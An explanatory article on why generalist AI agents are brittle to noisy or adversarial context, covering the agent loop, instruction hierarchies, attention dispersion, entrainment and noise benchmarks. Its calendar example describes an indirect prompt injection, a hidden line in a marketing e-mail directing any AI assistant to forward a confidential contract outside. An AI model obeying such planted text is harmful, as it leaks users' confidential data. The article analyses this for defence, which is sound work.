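# Generalist AI agents and their brittleness to noisy or adversarial context

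## What a generalist agent is and what enters its context

A generalist AI agent is a single AI model that handles many kinds of tasks by reading text and choosing actions. The actions are usually tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to run a search, open a file, send a message or change a record. People use these agents to write software, operate web browsers and do office work. The model's context window is all the text it can read at once when it produces its next output, including the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far. The agents are brittle because irrelevant, false or hostile text in the window can change what they do.

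### One model, many tasks

Engineers used to train separate models to play a video game and to steer a robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind instead trained one neural network, Gato, on 604 tasks. With a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), Gato played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm.

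Gato represented all its data as one kind of sequence. A token is a small unit of input or output, such as a word or a piece of a word, which the model processes as a number. Text tokens were numbered from 0 to 31,999. A continuous value, such as the torque on a robot's joint, became one of 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000 upwards, and images went in as patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network's only task was to estimate the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, $p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$. To act, Gato produced the tokens of an action one by one, and the software carried out the action and added the new observation to the end of the sequence.

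Many of Gato's tasks shared the same robot body and controls, so Reed and colleagues indicated the task only by putting a demonstration of it at the start of the sequence, which Gato then continued. Gato passed half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, although the specialist agents that had generated its Atari training data outperformed it. Its context window held only 1,024 tokens. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gato struggled with an unseen Atari game even after extra training, and that Reed and colleagues blamed the short window for its failure to learn from examples in context. Sridhar and colleagues built an agent that looked up the most similar moments in a few demonstrations and placed only those in the context. With that selection, a smaller model did better than an open-source version of Gato on games and robot tasks that neither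 had seen in training.

Today's generalist agents are built on large language models. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, calls the language model an agent's "policy core", the part that turns instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored memory into a decision. The same model can now do very different kinds of work. Anthropic offers a single model for coding, finance and the sciences (*Claude Fable 5.2*), and TechSpot reported in September 2026 that its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had improved at command-line coding, business workflows and browser tasks. Context windows have also grown. Claude Fable 5 accepts up to 1 million tokens of input (DeepLearning.AI, *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026), nearly a thousand times Gato's limit.

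An agent that can attempt many kinds of tasks is not necessarily equally good at all of them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, call an agent "generalizable" only if it performs consistently well across instructions, tasks and environments, especially those absent from its fine-tuning data. An agent that can book a flight on one airline's website may fail on another's.

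### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the forty e-mails in an inbox and enter a contract's deadline in a calendar. In one e-mail, the other party's lawyer moves the deadline to 28 March and asks everyone to update their calendars. An e-mail from an old thread gives the previous deadline, 14 March. A marketing e-mail contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward the contract to an outside address. The other thirty-seven e-mails are unrelated.

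Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works through a job, and an e-mail assistant can use the same loop:

1. The harness, meaning the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces output tokens. These usually include some reasoning, followed by either a message to the user or a tool call, here a call to open the first e-mail.
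3. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the whole enlarged prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

The third step makes the context grow. In Codex each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so nothing drops out. By the time the assistant writes to the calendar, its context contains all forty e-mails and its own remarks about them. If an e-mail averages 500 tokens, the e-mails take up 20,000 tokens, about twenty times Gato's window and 2% of Fable 5's. Since the harness resends everything at each call, an assistant that opened the e-mails one at a time would send about 410,000 tokens of e-mail in total. Bolin acknowledges that the traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length, but explains that caching avoids most of the repeated computation.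 A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. In that case Codex keeps the context from filling up by compaction, which replaces earlier material with a shorter stand-in.

Many agents add two stages to this loop. In Xu's general version, the agent also looks up relevant items in a separate memory before it acts, and a checker examines each proposed action before the harness executes it. One common check compares the tool call with a schema, a fixed description of the fields the tool accepts. This check would reject a calendar entry without a valid date, but it would accept 14 March even if the correct date were 28 March.

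### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

The model receives all this as one long sequence, with special tokens marking where each message begins and what role it has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The application sets the role, so an e-mail cannot promote itself to a system message by claiming to be one. In the calendar task the tags fall like this:

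| Text in the window | Role tag | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| General rules and the assistant's job description | system, developer | the companies behind the model and the application |
| The request to enter the contract deadline | user | the user |
| Reasoning and tool calls so far | assistant | the model |
| The forty e-mails | tool | the lawyer, the marketer and all the other senders |

A tag records the channel through which text arrived, which is a poor guide to who wrote it. Text from the lawyer and text from the marketer carry the same tag. The user tag can also contain text the user didn't write. Codex uses it for an automatic description of the working folder, and people paste web pages into their requests without reading them to the end.

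The tags matter because of the instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instructions prevail when they conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) after observing that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They compared this to an operating system that runs every instruction with full access to the machine. Under their rule, a model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it is "aligned" with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should agree to speak Spanish but refuse to sell a car for $1. It should also decline to explain the Navier–Stokes equation, which is harmless but unrelated to selling cars. OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest priority, is system, developer, user, tool (*Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*, 2026).

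Tool outputs are difficult to handle because an assistant should act on some of the instructions in them and ignore others. For training purposes, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction encountered during browsing or tool use as one to ignore. OpenAI later adopted a looser rule, under which text in tool outputs, attachments and quotations has no authority by default, and any instruction inside it counts as information. A user can still delegate authority to such text, even implicitly. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file. The lawyer's request to update calendars is a similar case, since it contains the date the user needs. The marketer's hidden line arrives under the same tag and in the same grammatical form, but the assistant should not act on it. OpenAI asks the model to use context and common sense to tell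 such cases apart. The model should follow instructions that are clearly intended and low in risk, ignore those unrelated to the task, and ask the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. This is sensible advice, but the outcome depends on the model's judgement in each case.

Models learn this ranking through training, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-priority request. Agents also take instructions from more sources than a handful of roles can rank. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each instruction in a prompt an explicit privilege number and told the models that lower numbers take priority. The best models passed fewer than half of the 853 tasks, which had up to twelve levels and contained open conflicts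 with no disguised attacks.

That figure should be read with care because the scoring was all or nothing. A coding task in the set had about six winning style rules, so a model with an independent 86% chance of following each one would pass only about 40% of such tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found that the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by more than 8% when they changed only the format of the prompt, which is harder to attribute to the scoring.

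### How attention combines the text

Gato and the language models behind today's agents are transformers, a network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer combines the contents of its window through an operation known as attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Roughly, the query encodes what would be useful at this position, the key encodes what a token has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on. To update position $i$, the network compares its query with the key of every token $j$ up to that point and converts the results into weights with the softmax function:

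$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. A token whose score is one higher than another's receives about 2.7 times as much weight. The weights are all positive and add up to one, so unrelated text always takes some weight away from relevant text, which can matter more in long contexts. The formula has no term for trust, so a role tag can influence the result only through the queries, keys and values that the network has learned to compute.

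### Irrelevant, misleading and adversarial text

In the calendar task, the thirty-seven unrelated e-mails are distractors, meaning irrelevant text that may pull the model away from the task. The e-mail with the old date is misleading. It concerns the right contract and gives a deadline in the right form, but following it puts the wrong day in the calendar. Researchers call a distractor that resembles the relevant material but lacks the answer a hard negative. All of these e-mails count as noise because nobody planted them to cause harm. An e-mail that broke off halfway would also be noise.

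The marketing e-mail is adversarial because someone wrote the hidden line to change what the agent does. Hiding instructions in content that an agent will read during its task is called indirect prompt injection. Whether content is adversarial depends on the intent behind it, which the wording may not reveal. If a fraudster had sent the e-mail with the 14 March date, it would be an attack, even though its text could be identical to that of a genuine leftover.

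The possible damage also differs. Unrelated e-mails may cause the assistant to overlook the lawyer's message. The old thread leads to a calendar entry that looks normal but is wrong. The hidden line could cause the assistant to send a confidential contract to a stranger, which is no part of its task. Each case also presents a different obstacle to filtering. The assistant can discard a lunch invitation after reading that e-mail alone, but it can detect that the date in the old e-mail has lapsed only by comparing it with the lawyer's later message. The marketer can rewrite the hidden line after every failed attempt.

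### Why generality makes this harder

A narrow program for the same job might take the deadline from a form with a single date field. It would reject a lunch invitation or a marketing slogan because neither is a date. It would still accept a wrong date, so narrowness protects much better against stray text and planted commands than against plausible errors. Databases can have a strong form of this protection. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Parameterised queries send the command and the data separately, so the database engine can never execute the data as a command.

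In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models have no equivalent separation because they only predict the next token from the text so far. He concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that they should aim to reduce its likelihood and impact.

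A language model with one fixed job can follow a fixed rule for handling instructions in its input. Wallace and colleagues point out that a summariser, for example, should treat every such instruction as text to summarise. A general assistant would be much less useful if it always applied that rule, because its work includes following a README or acting on a lawyer's message. It has to accept almost any text and then work out what the text is for.

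Giving an agent tools for many domains usually lowers its performance, even when nobody attacks it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks in two settings. In one, each model had the tools made for that type of task. In the other, it had the pooled tools of every domain and had to work out which ones the request called for, as a deployed assistant must. Most models' average scores were roughly 10% to 30% lower in the pooled setting. GPT-5's fell from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by only 7%. Several models improved on search tasks because they found useful tools from other domains. For example, one agent queried a catalogue of AI models directly, while its counterpart with the narrower toolset relied on web search results. All ten models date from 2025, and newer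 ones may lose less. Still, the differences between them suggest that coping with a crowded context is partly a separate skill from doing the tasks themselves, since GPT-5 had by far the highest average with the narrow toolsets but its score fell by about three times the percentage that Sonnet 4.5's did.

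## How irrelevant text changes a model's answer

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that irrelevant text lowers a language model's accuracy. Shi and colleagues found that year that one irrelevant clause could make models fail school maths problems they otherwise solved reliably. *Lost in the Middle*, also published in 2023, reported that models made poorer use of information in the middle of a long input than at either end. Later studies of models' internals support two mechanisms. The first is dispersion, in which every extra token takes a little attention away from the relevant ones, so the loss of accuracy depends on the amount of text. The second is interference, in which the content of the irrelevant text enters the computation of the answer, so even one short sentence can reduce accuracy.

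### Dispersion

A transformer layer runs the attention operation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Suppose that a head reads a window of $N$ tokens, that one of them is relevant, and that its score exceeds the score of each of the others by $D$. If the others all score $s$, the softmax function gives the relevant token the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{s+D}}{e^{s+D} + (N-1)e^{s}} = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + N - 1}$$

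As the window grows, the relevant token's lead $D$ stays the same but the number of competing tokens increases. To keep a given weight $w$, the token needs a lead of $D = \ln(N-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$, so every tenfold increase in length requires a lead about 2.3 larger.

| Tokens in the window | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
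| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

In the calendar task, with its 20,000 tokens of e-mail, a token in the lawyer's message that scores 5 above the background would get about 0.7% of the head's attention. Real scores are less uniform than this estimate assumes, and hard negatives reduce that share further. If a token in the old e-mail scores 4 above the background, it gets as much attention as 55 unrelated tokens.

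Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that some version of this must happen in every ordinary transformer. If the $n$ scores entering a softmax all lie within a fixed range of width $\delta$, each weight lies between $e^{-\delta/\theta}/n$ and $e^{\delta/\theta}/n$, where $\theta$ is the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax and normally equals 1. All the weights therefore shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The theorem extends this to whole networks that have a finite vocabulary, a temperature above zero, and only feedforward layers and softmax attention over the entire input, because their scores stay within fixed limits however long the input becomes. For any threshold $\varepsilon$, no token's weight in such a network exceeds $\varepsilon$ once $n$ is larger than $e^{\delta/\theta}/\varepsilon$.

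How soon that point arrives depends on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's small open models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. This gap averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. A token's lead cannot exceed the gap, so a Gemma 2B head with the average gap could give one token at most about 7% of its attention in that file. But the gap varied greatly between heads. The widest in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and a head that kept that gap could still give one token 72% of its attention in a context of a million tokens. The theorem therefore guarantees that attention eventually disperses, but some heads may avoid this at the context lengths people use today.

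### Whether diluted attention changes the output

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, so a small weight on the relevant token does harm only if the other tokens contribute something to the sum. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about an artificial memory task. Each string is a series of "write", "ignore" and "read" instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1, and after every "read" the model must give the bit that followed the latest "write". A network can learn to give the ignored tokens value vectors that add nothing to the sum. The sum is then small but points in the right direction, and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size, can restore its strength. The argument requires the number of "write" tokens to stay bounded as the string grows.

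In natural text it is harder to make the values of irrelevant tokens vanish, because a token about a deadline may be relevant to one request and irrelevant to the next. Transformers of this kind compute a token's value from the text before it, so if the question comes last, the network has to compute the values for all the documents before processing the question that determines which are relevant.

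Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents followed by a query and output the four-digit code of the document that best answered it. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. At the layer where the model settles on the first digit of its answer, they split the attention output into the part from the relevant document and the part from all the others. The table compares their results on MS MARCO, a set of search queries, with those of a conventional retriever built from the same base model.

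| Documents | Relevant document's share of the attention output | BlockSearch correct | Conventional retriever correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The magnitude of the relevant part of the output fell from 43.0 to 0.2, while that of the whole output fell only from 47.5 to 30.3. Irrelevant documents supplied almost all of what remained, so normalisation could not restore the relevant signal. It could have done so if the irrelevant values had vanished, because the total output would then have shrunk along with the relevant part. The recovery that Liu and colleagues described was therefore not possible in this model.

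The conventional retriever in the last column shows how much of BlockSearch's decline to attribute to dispersion. It compares each document with the query separately, so extra documents cannot dilute its attention. It still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, because Gollapudi and colleagues had filled the collection with hard negatives, and a larger collection contained more of them. The two systems did equally well up to 1,000 documents, and BlockSearch fell behind only beyond that. Even then, dispersion was not its only problem. With 500 documents, at least one head in the layer ranked the relevant document first for 98% of queries. With 10,000, that happened for only 8%, because other documents usually scored higher than the relevant one.

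The same caution applies to their test of a commercial model, Gemini-3-flash, whose score fell from 95.0% to 16.2% as the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000. The conventional retriever's score fell about as far, and nobody outside Google can inspect Gemini's attention, so the result is compatible with dispersion but weak evidence for it.

### Repairs to the attention formula

Each condition of the theorem suggests a way around it. One is to let the scores grow with the length of the input. Scalable softmax, or SSMax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies every score by $s \ln N$, where $s$ is a learned constant. A lead of $D$ becomes $sD \ln N$, and the weight becomes

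$$w = \frac{N^{sD}}{N^{sD} + N - 1} \approx \frac{1}{1 + N^{1-sD}}$$

When $sD$ equals 1, the relevant token keeps about half the weight at any length, and when $sD$ is greater than 1, its share rises with length. Gollapudi and colleagues added SSMax to BlockSearch, and accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%. The fix was partial, since the relevant document received only 1.9% of the attention at the layer in question, up from 0.18%. A large multiplier does not help a document that has no lead over the closest competing documents.

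They also tried a sink, an extra constant in the denominator that absorbs attention when no token scores highly. OpenAI's gpt-oss models contain one. Accuracy reached only 2.5%. This fits the formula, because a larger denominator reduces every token's weight by the same factor, so the relevant token's share of the output doesn't change.

Another repair reduces $N$. In a version of BlockSearch with sparse attention, the model ranked the documents by their attention scores partway through its layers, and the later layers read only the top 256, the same number the model had seen in training. With 10,000 documents, this version scored 18.8% on MS MARCO and 78.5% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two passages, compared with 20.2% and 79.5% for the conventional retriever. However, the later layers cannot use any document left out of the top 256.

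On LIMIT, a benchmark that is hard for conventional retrievers, SSMax and the shortlist together found a correct document for 13.5% of queries in a collection of 10,000 documents, compared with 2.9% for the conventional retriever. The same combination reached 50.1% with 46 documents, so accuracy still declined with length, though more slowly.

A further option is to replace the softmax. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, studied a function called entmax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero:

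$$w_i = \max\bigl(0,\ (\alpha - 1)z_i - \tau\bigr)^{\frac{1}{\alpha - 1}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the token's score, $\alpha$ is a number greater than 1, and the threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights add up to one. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the setting in their experiments, a token that leads all others by 2 or more gets all the weight, however many other tokens there are, because the others all fall below the threshold. But if a distractor leads the relevant token by 2 or more, the relevant token gets zero weight and that head passes on nothing from it.

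Plain entmax can discard too much, so Vasylenko and colleagues added a learned scaling for each head that adapts to the length of the input. They trained small models to recall the value paired with a key in sequences of 64 tokens, then tested them on sequences 1,024 times as long. The adaptive version answered 95.3% correctly, SSMax 26.7%, plain entmax 9.3% and softmax 3.0%. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on text sequences of 2,048 tokens. In a simple search for a planted item among 16,000 tokens, the adaptive version scored 97.4%, SSMax 75.2% and softmax 0.8%. In a harder version of the search, the adaptive version scored only 25.4% at 8,000 tokens. On a sorting task, every method failed at eight times the training length. These large gains come from models far smaller than those that run agents.

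A model can also concentrate its attention on the wrong part of its input. Liu and colleagues trained models with a penalty on spread-out attention, which cut errors on the memory task by about a factor of ten but never eliminated them. Some of these models put nearly all their attention on an outdated "write" instruction. Training on the rare kinds of sequence that had caused the errors worked best, but even then only 6 of 25 models made no detectable mistake.

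### Separating length from content

A longer input usually also makes the task harder, as the experiment with 10,000 documents showed. In *Context Rot* (July 2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty in 18 models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three work at Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in short contexts. The paper's title has become the usual name for the fall in a model's reliability as its context gets longer.

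In their main test, they planted a sentence, the "needle", in a long body of essays or research papers and asked a question that only the needle answered. They kept the needle and question the same while lengthening the surrounding text. All the models became less reliable as the text grew, and they declined faster when the question and needle had less similar wording. Most models could answer even the questions with dissimilar wording when the input was short, so those questions were not too difficult in themselves. Dispersion would produce this pattern, because a weaker match between question and needle means a smaller lead $D$, which disappears at a smaller $N$.

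Hong and colleagues then added distractors. For the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", the correct answer in the text was to write every week. One distractor gave advice from a college professor, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger when the surrounding text was longer. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others of similar length. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

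A more realistic test used questions about a user's past chats. The full history averaged 113,000 tokens, and a version with only the relevant parts averaged 300. All the models did better with the short version, even when they could reason at length before answering. When asked how many days separated two events, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. This comparison isolates the effect of length less well than the needle test does, because the full history also contained distractors and required a search. In the needle test, placing the needle at eleven different positions made no notable difference, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*.

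Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that models lose accuracy on long inputs even when they retrieve the relevant text perfectly. If so, an agent may quote a lawyer's new deadline correctly and still make a mistake when it uses the date.

### Contextual entrainment

The second mechanism, which Niu and colleagues (2025) called contextual entrainment, can operate in a prompt of a dozen words. They found that any token that has appeared in the context becomes more probable as the next output, even if it has nothing to do with the question. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that states that the capital of Japan is Tokyo and continues "The capital of China is". The first statement is true but irrelevant, and it raises the probability that the model answers "Tokyo" instead of "Beijing".

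In the calendar task, the old e-mail would likewise make "14" more probable when the assistant writes the date. Entrainment is closely related to a useful ability, since an assistant needs the context to make the right tokens more probable when it copies a name or a file path.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the effect for whole sentences in 26 open models. In one set of tests on six models, putting a sentence in the prompt made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as probable, on a geometric average, when the model scored that sentence as its answer. This shift also affected the answers the models wrote. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, answered 79.4% of factual questions correctly without added context, 44.7% after a true statement about something else, and 22.4% after a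 false statement about the subject of the question.

Agents run on instruction-tuned models, which were less affected by irrelevant text. An irrelevant true statement lowered the scores of the tuned Gemma and Llama by about 6 percentage points and didn't lower the tuned Mistral's. A false one still lowered all three models' scores by 12 to 24 points.

Larger models copied less. In the Qwen3 family, adding an irrelevant sentence of opinion to the prompt made the tokens in that sentence about 50 times as probable in the smallest model and 28 times as probable in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. However, it also raised the probability of other sentences that were not in the prompt and did not fit the question, and did so more in the larger models. Liu and Chu interpret this as a shift from copying words to picking up topic and style.

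A small number of attention heads account for much of the effect. Liu and Chu switched off between 2% and 4% of the heads in each of six models and roughly halved entrainment. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points on questions with irrelevant context and fell by 2.3 points on questions without any. Niu and colleagues had described the heads as mostly specific to one kind of fact, such as capitals. Zheng and Shi searched for them separately in 19 kinds of relation in Llama-3.1-8B and found many of the same ones repeatedly. Heads from one relation worked best on that relation, less well on related ones and worst on unrelated ones, so the mechanism seems partly shared across relations and partly specialised.

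Entrainment explains why a wrong token gains probability, and since probabilities add up to one, the right answer must lose some. In some cases the right answer's own logit also falls, which entrainment does not explain.

### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss through the layers of several open models. It divides context into five classes, illustrated with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how much each piece of text changed the logit of "Berlin" when placed before the prompt.

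| Class | Text before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden: states the answer | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual: states a wrong answer | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related: the same relation for another subject | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant: a coherent sentence on another topic | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
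| Irrelevant, with more content words | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Random: a stray word | Calculator. | −0.2 |

A fall of 2.3 in the logit of "Berlin" divides its odds by ten against any token whose logit has not changed. In this example, the longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as the false claim about Munich. The sentence about France raised it, although true but irrelevant facts did harm in the entrainment studies. Both results can hold because such a sentence indicates that a capital should come next, but raises the logit of "Paris" even more than that of "Berlin".

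Kukreja and colleagues found that the network still built up facts about Germany at the position of the word "Germany", so a loss of that information was not the cause. The heads in the middle layers that look for a suitable answer in the context largely ignored the unrelated words. But other heads copied content from the irrelevant sentence to the last position in the prompt, where the model computes its next token. When the researchers reset the output of all the middle-layer heads at that position to its value without the sentence, they recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit. The same reset also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of golden context, so it would be useless as a defence.

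To find more specific targets, they gave each head $h$ an intrusion score, averaged over $M$ test prompts:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_h^{(i)} \, \max\!\left(0,\; c_h^{(i,\,\text{clean})} - c_h^{(i,\,\text{irrelevant})}\right)$$

Here $a_h$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position to the irrelevant text, and $c_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, measured first without that text and then with it. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the sentence about computers and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 1.0 to 0.7, it scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 on that prompt. A head scores zero if it gives the sentence no attention or if its contribution to "Berlin" doesn't fall. Kukreja and colleagues call the high-scoring heads intrusion heads. None of the top twenty were among the heads that earlier work had linked to entrainment.

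They then split the output of these heads into the part that came from the irrelevant sentence and the part that came from everything else. The first part promoted words such as "computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because of the second part, as the heads were now passing on less information from the question. This resembles dispersion on a small scale, since the more a head attends to the sentence about computers, the less it attends to the words of the question.

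Masking irrelevant text from an attention head removes the unwanted content and returns the freed attention to the other tokens. If the head had given 40% of its attention to that text, the mask would multiply the other tokens' contribution to its output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Kukreja and colleagues used only simple factual prompts to choose about ten attention heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total. They left out heads that the models also need for reading useful context. They then masked the chosen heads and tested the models on two sets of maths problems and two sets of questions about documents, all with irrelevant material added. Masking recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average, between 48.5% and 63.3% depending on the task. Masking the top twenty heads, including those also needed for reading useful context, recovered only 30.5%.

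For comparison, the researchers replaced the model's entire internal state at the last position in one layer with the state from a run without the distracting text. This recovered 97.6% of the loss on average, which suggests that nearly all the damage passes through that one position. The method isn't useful in practice because it requires a clean copy of the prompt, which could simply be given to the model instead. The mask needs no clean copy at run time, but someone has to mark which part of the prompt it should apply to.

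The circuit analysis used five base models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All were released between 2019 and 2024 and have at most about 8 billion parameters. Kukreja and colleagues did not test code, conversations or hostile text, so the 57% figure may not apply to an agent with tool outputs in its context.

### What dispersion and interference leave unexplained

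In the N-back task, a model reads a stream of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of places earlier. Models often wrongly report a match for lures, which are letters that match one at a slightly different distance. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tests two explanations for this error against each other. The model's attention may be too imprecise to settle on the right place, or it may settle there but the other letters still corrupt the decision.

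In 15 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the evidence favoured the second explanation. When models missed a true match, the attention heads that carry the task had attended to the wrong place in only 7% to 16% of cases. Lures did draw attention to the wrong letter, but with a distance of two, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state could still recognise 95% of the lures that the model had accepted as matches. The internal state therefore contained information that could identify most of these lures, but the model made little use of it when deciding.

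Gong then tested two interventions. Sharpening attention raised sensitivity, a measure that is zero at chance, by only about 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters were in the other positions raised it by 0.60, and this gain was larger in bigger models. Each sequence had only 24 letters, so the experiment cannot show how much dispersion matters in a window of a million tokens.

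Dispersion therefore better explains why a model fails to use a passage surrounded by a very large amount of text. Interference better explains why a short addition makes an answer worse, or why two additions of the same length have different effects. But the two are hard to separate in a large collection, because more text usually brings more distractors.

Some findings fit neither mechanism well. Hong and colleagues found that all 18 models did better, on average across the tests, when they shuffled the sentences of the background text. The words and the number of tokens stayed the same, which leaves the order as the cause, and they had no explanation for it. In another test, they asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. As the run grew to thousands of words, some models produced words that were not in the input, which entrainment would not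 predict.

Training may account for part of the remaining loss. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list positional under-training as a limit on long contexts, separate from the crowding of the softmax. Training includes few examples of text at the far end of a model's context window, so the model learns less about how to handle those positions. Neither better attention formulas nor masking a few heads would remove that weakness.

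## How much agents lose when their inputs are noisy

The experiments on dispersion and interference mostly used small open models and short prompts. To measure how much noise lowers a working agent's score, researchers take tasks with known answers, add noise that leaves a correct solution possible, and compare the scores with and without it. They usually report the relative loss, $(C-P)/C$, where $C$ is the clean score and $P$ is the score under noise. For example, a fall from 20% to 10% is a drop of 10 percentage points and a relative loss of 50%. In two broad tests from 2026, average relative losses ranged from about 17% to 26% depending on the type of task, and losses for individual models ranged from 2.5% to more than 50%.

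### Irrelevant documents, old chats and hard negatives

*Lost in the Noise*, first published in January 2026, introduced NoisyBench, a set of 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets. Some questions require facts from retrieved documents, and others test maths, logic or science. There are also multiple-choice tests of a model's values and biases, and customer-service tasks that require tools. Seven models answered the questions in four conditions. The clean condition contained only the original task, and the other three put irrelevant text before it: random documents, random chatbot conversations from other people, or hard negatives. If a dataset had no hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and a filter discarded any that changed the answer or gave it away.

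Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on clean input, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chat history and 48.0 with hard negatives, a relative loss of 38%. Hard negatives lowered its score more than chat histories did, even though the chat histories were usually the longest of the three kinds of distractor, so length alone cannot explain the loss. The order of the distractors by harm also varied between models. Qwen3-30B, unlike Gemini, scored lower with random documents (45.5) than with random chat history (49.4).

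The paper's abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure depends on how the benchmark averages its eleven scores. It uses the harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{11}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_{11}}}$$

The harmonic mean is calculated from the reciprocals of the scores, so one score near zero pulls it down sharply. A model with ten scores of 60 and one of 1 has an ordinary mean of 54.6 but a harmonic mean of 9.4. The 80% drop comes from the weakest of the seven models, which scored close to zero on one dataset and was not state of the art. The ordinary mean of the same scores falls by about 45%, which is still a large loss. The version of the paper listed for ICLR 2026 has a different subtitle, but its abstract repeats the 80% figure.

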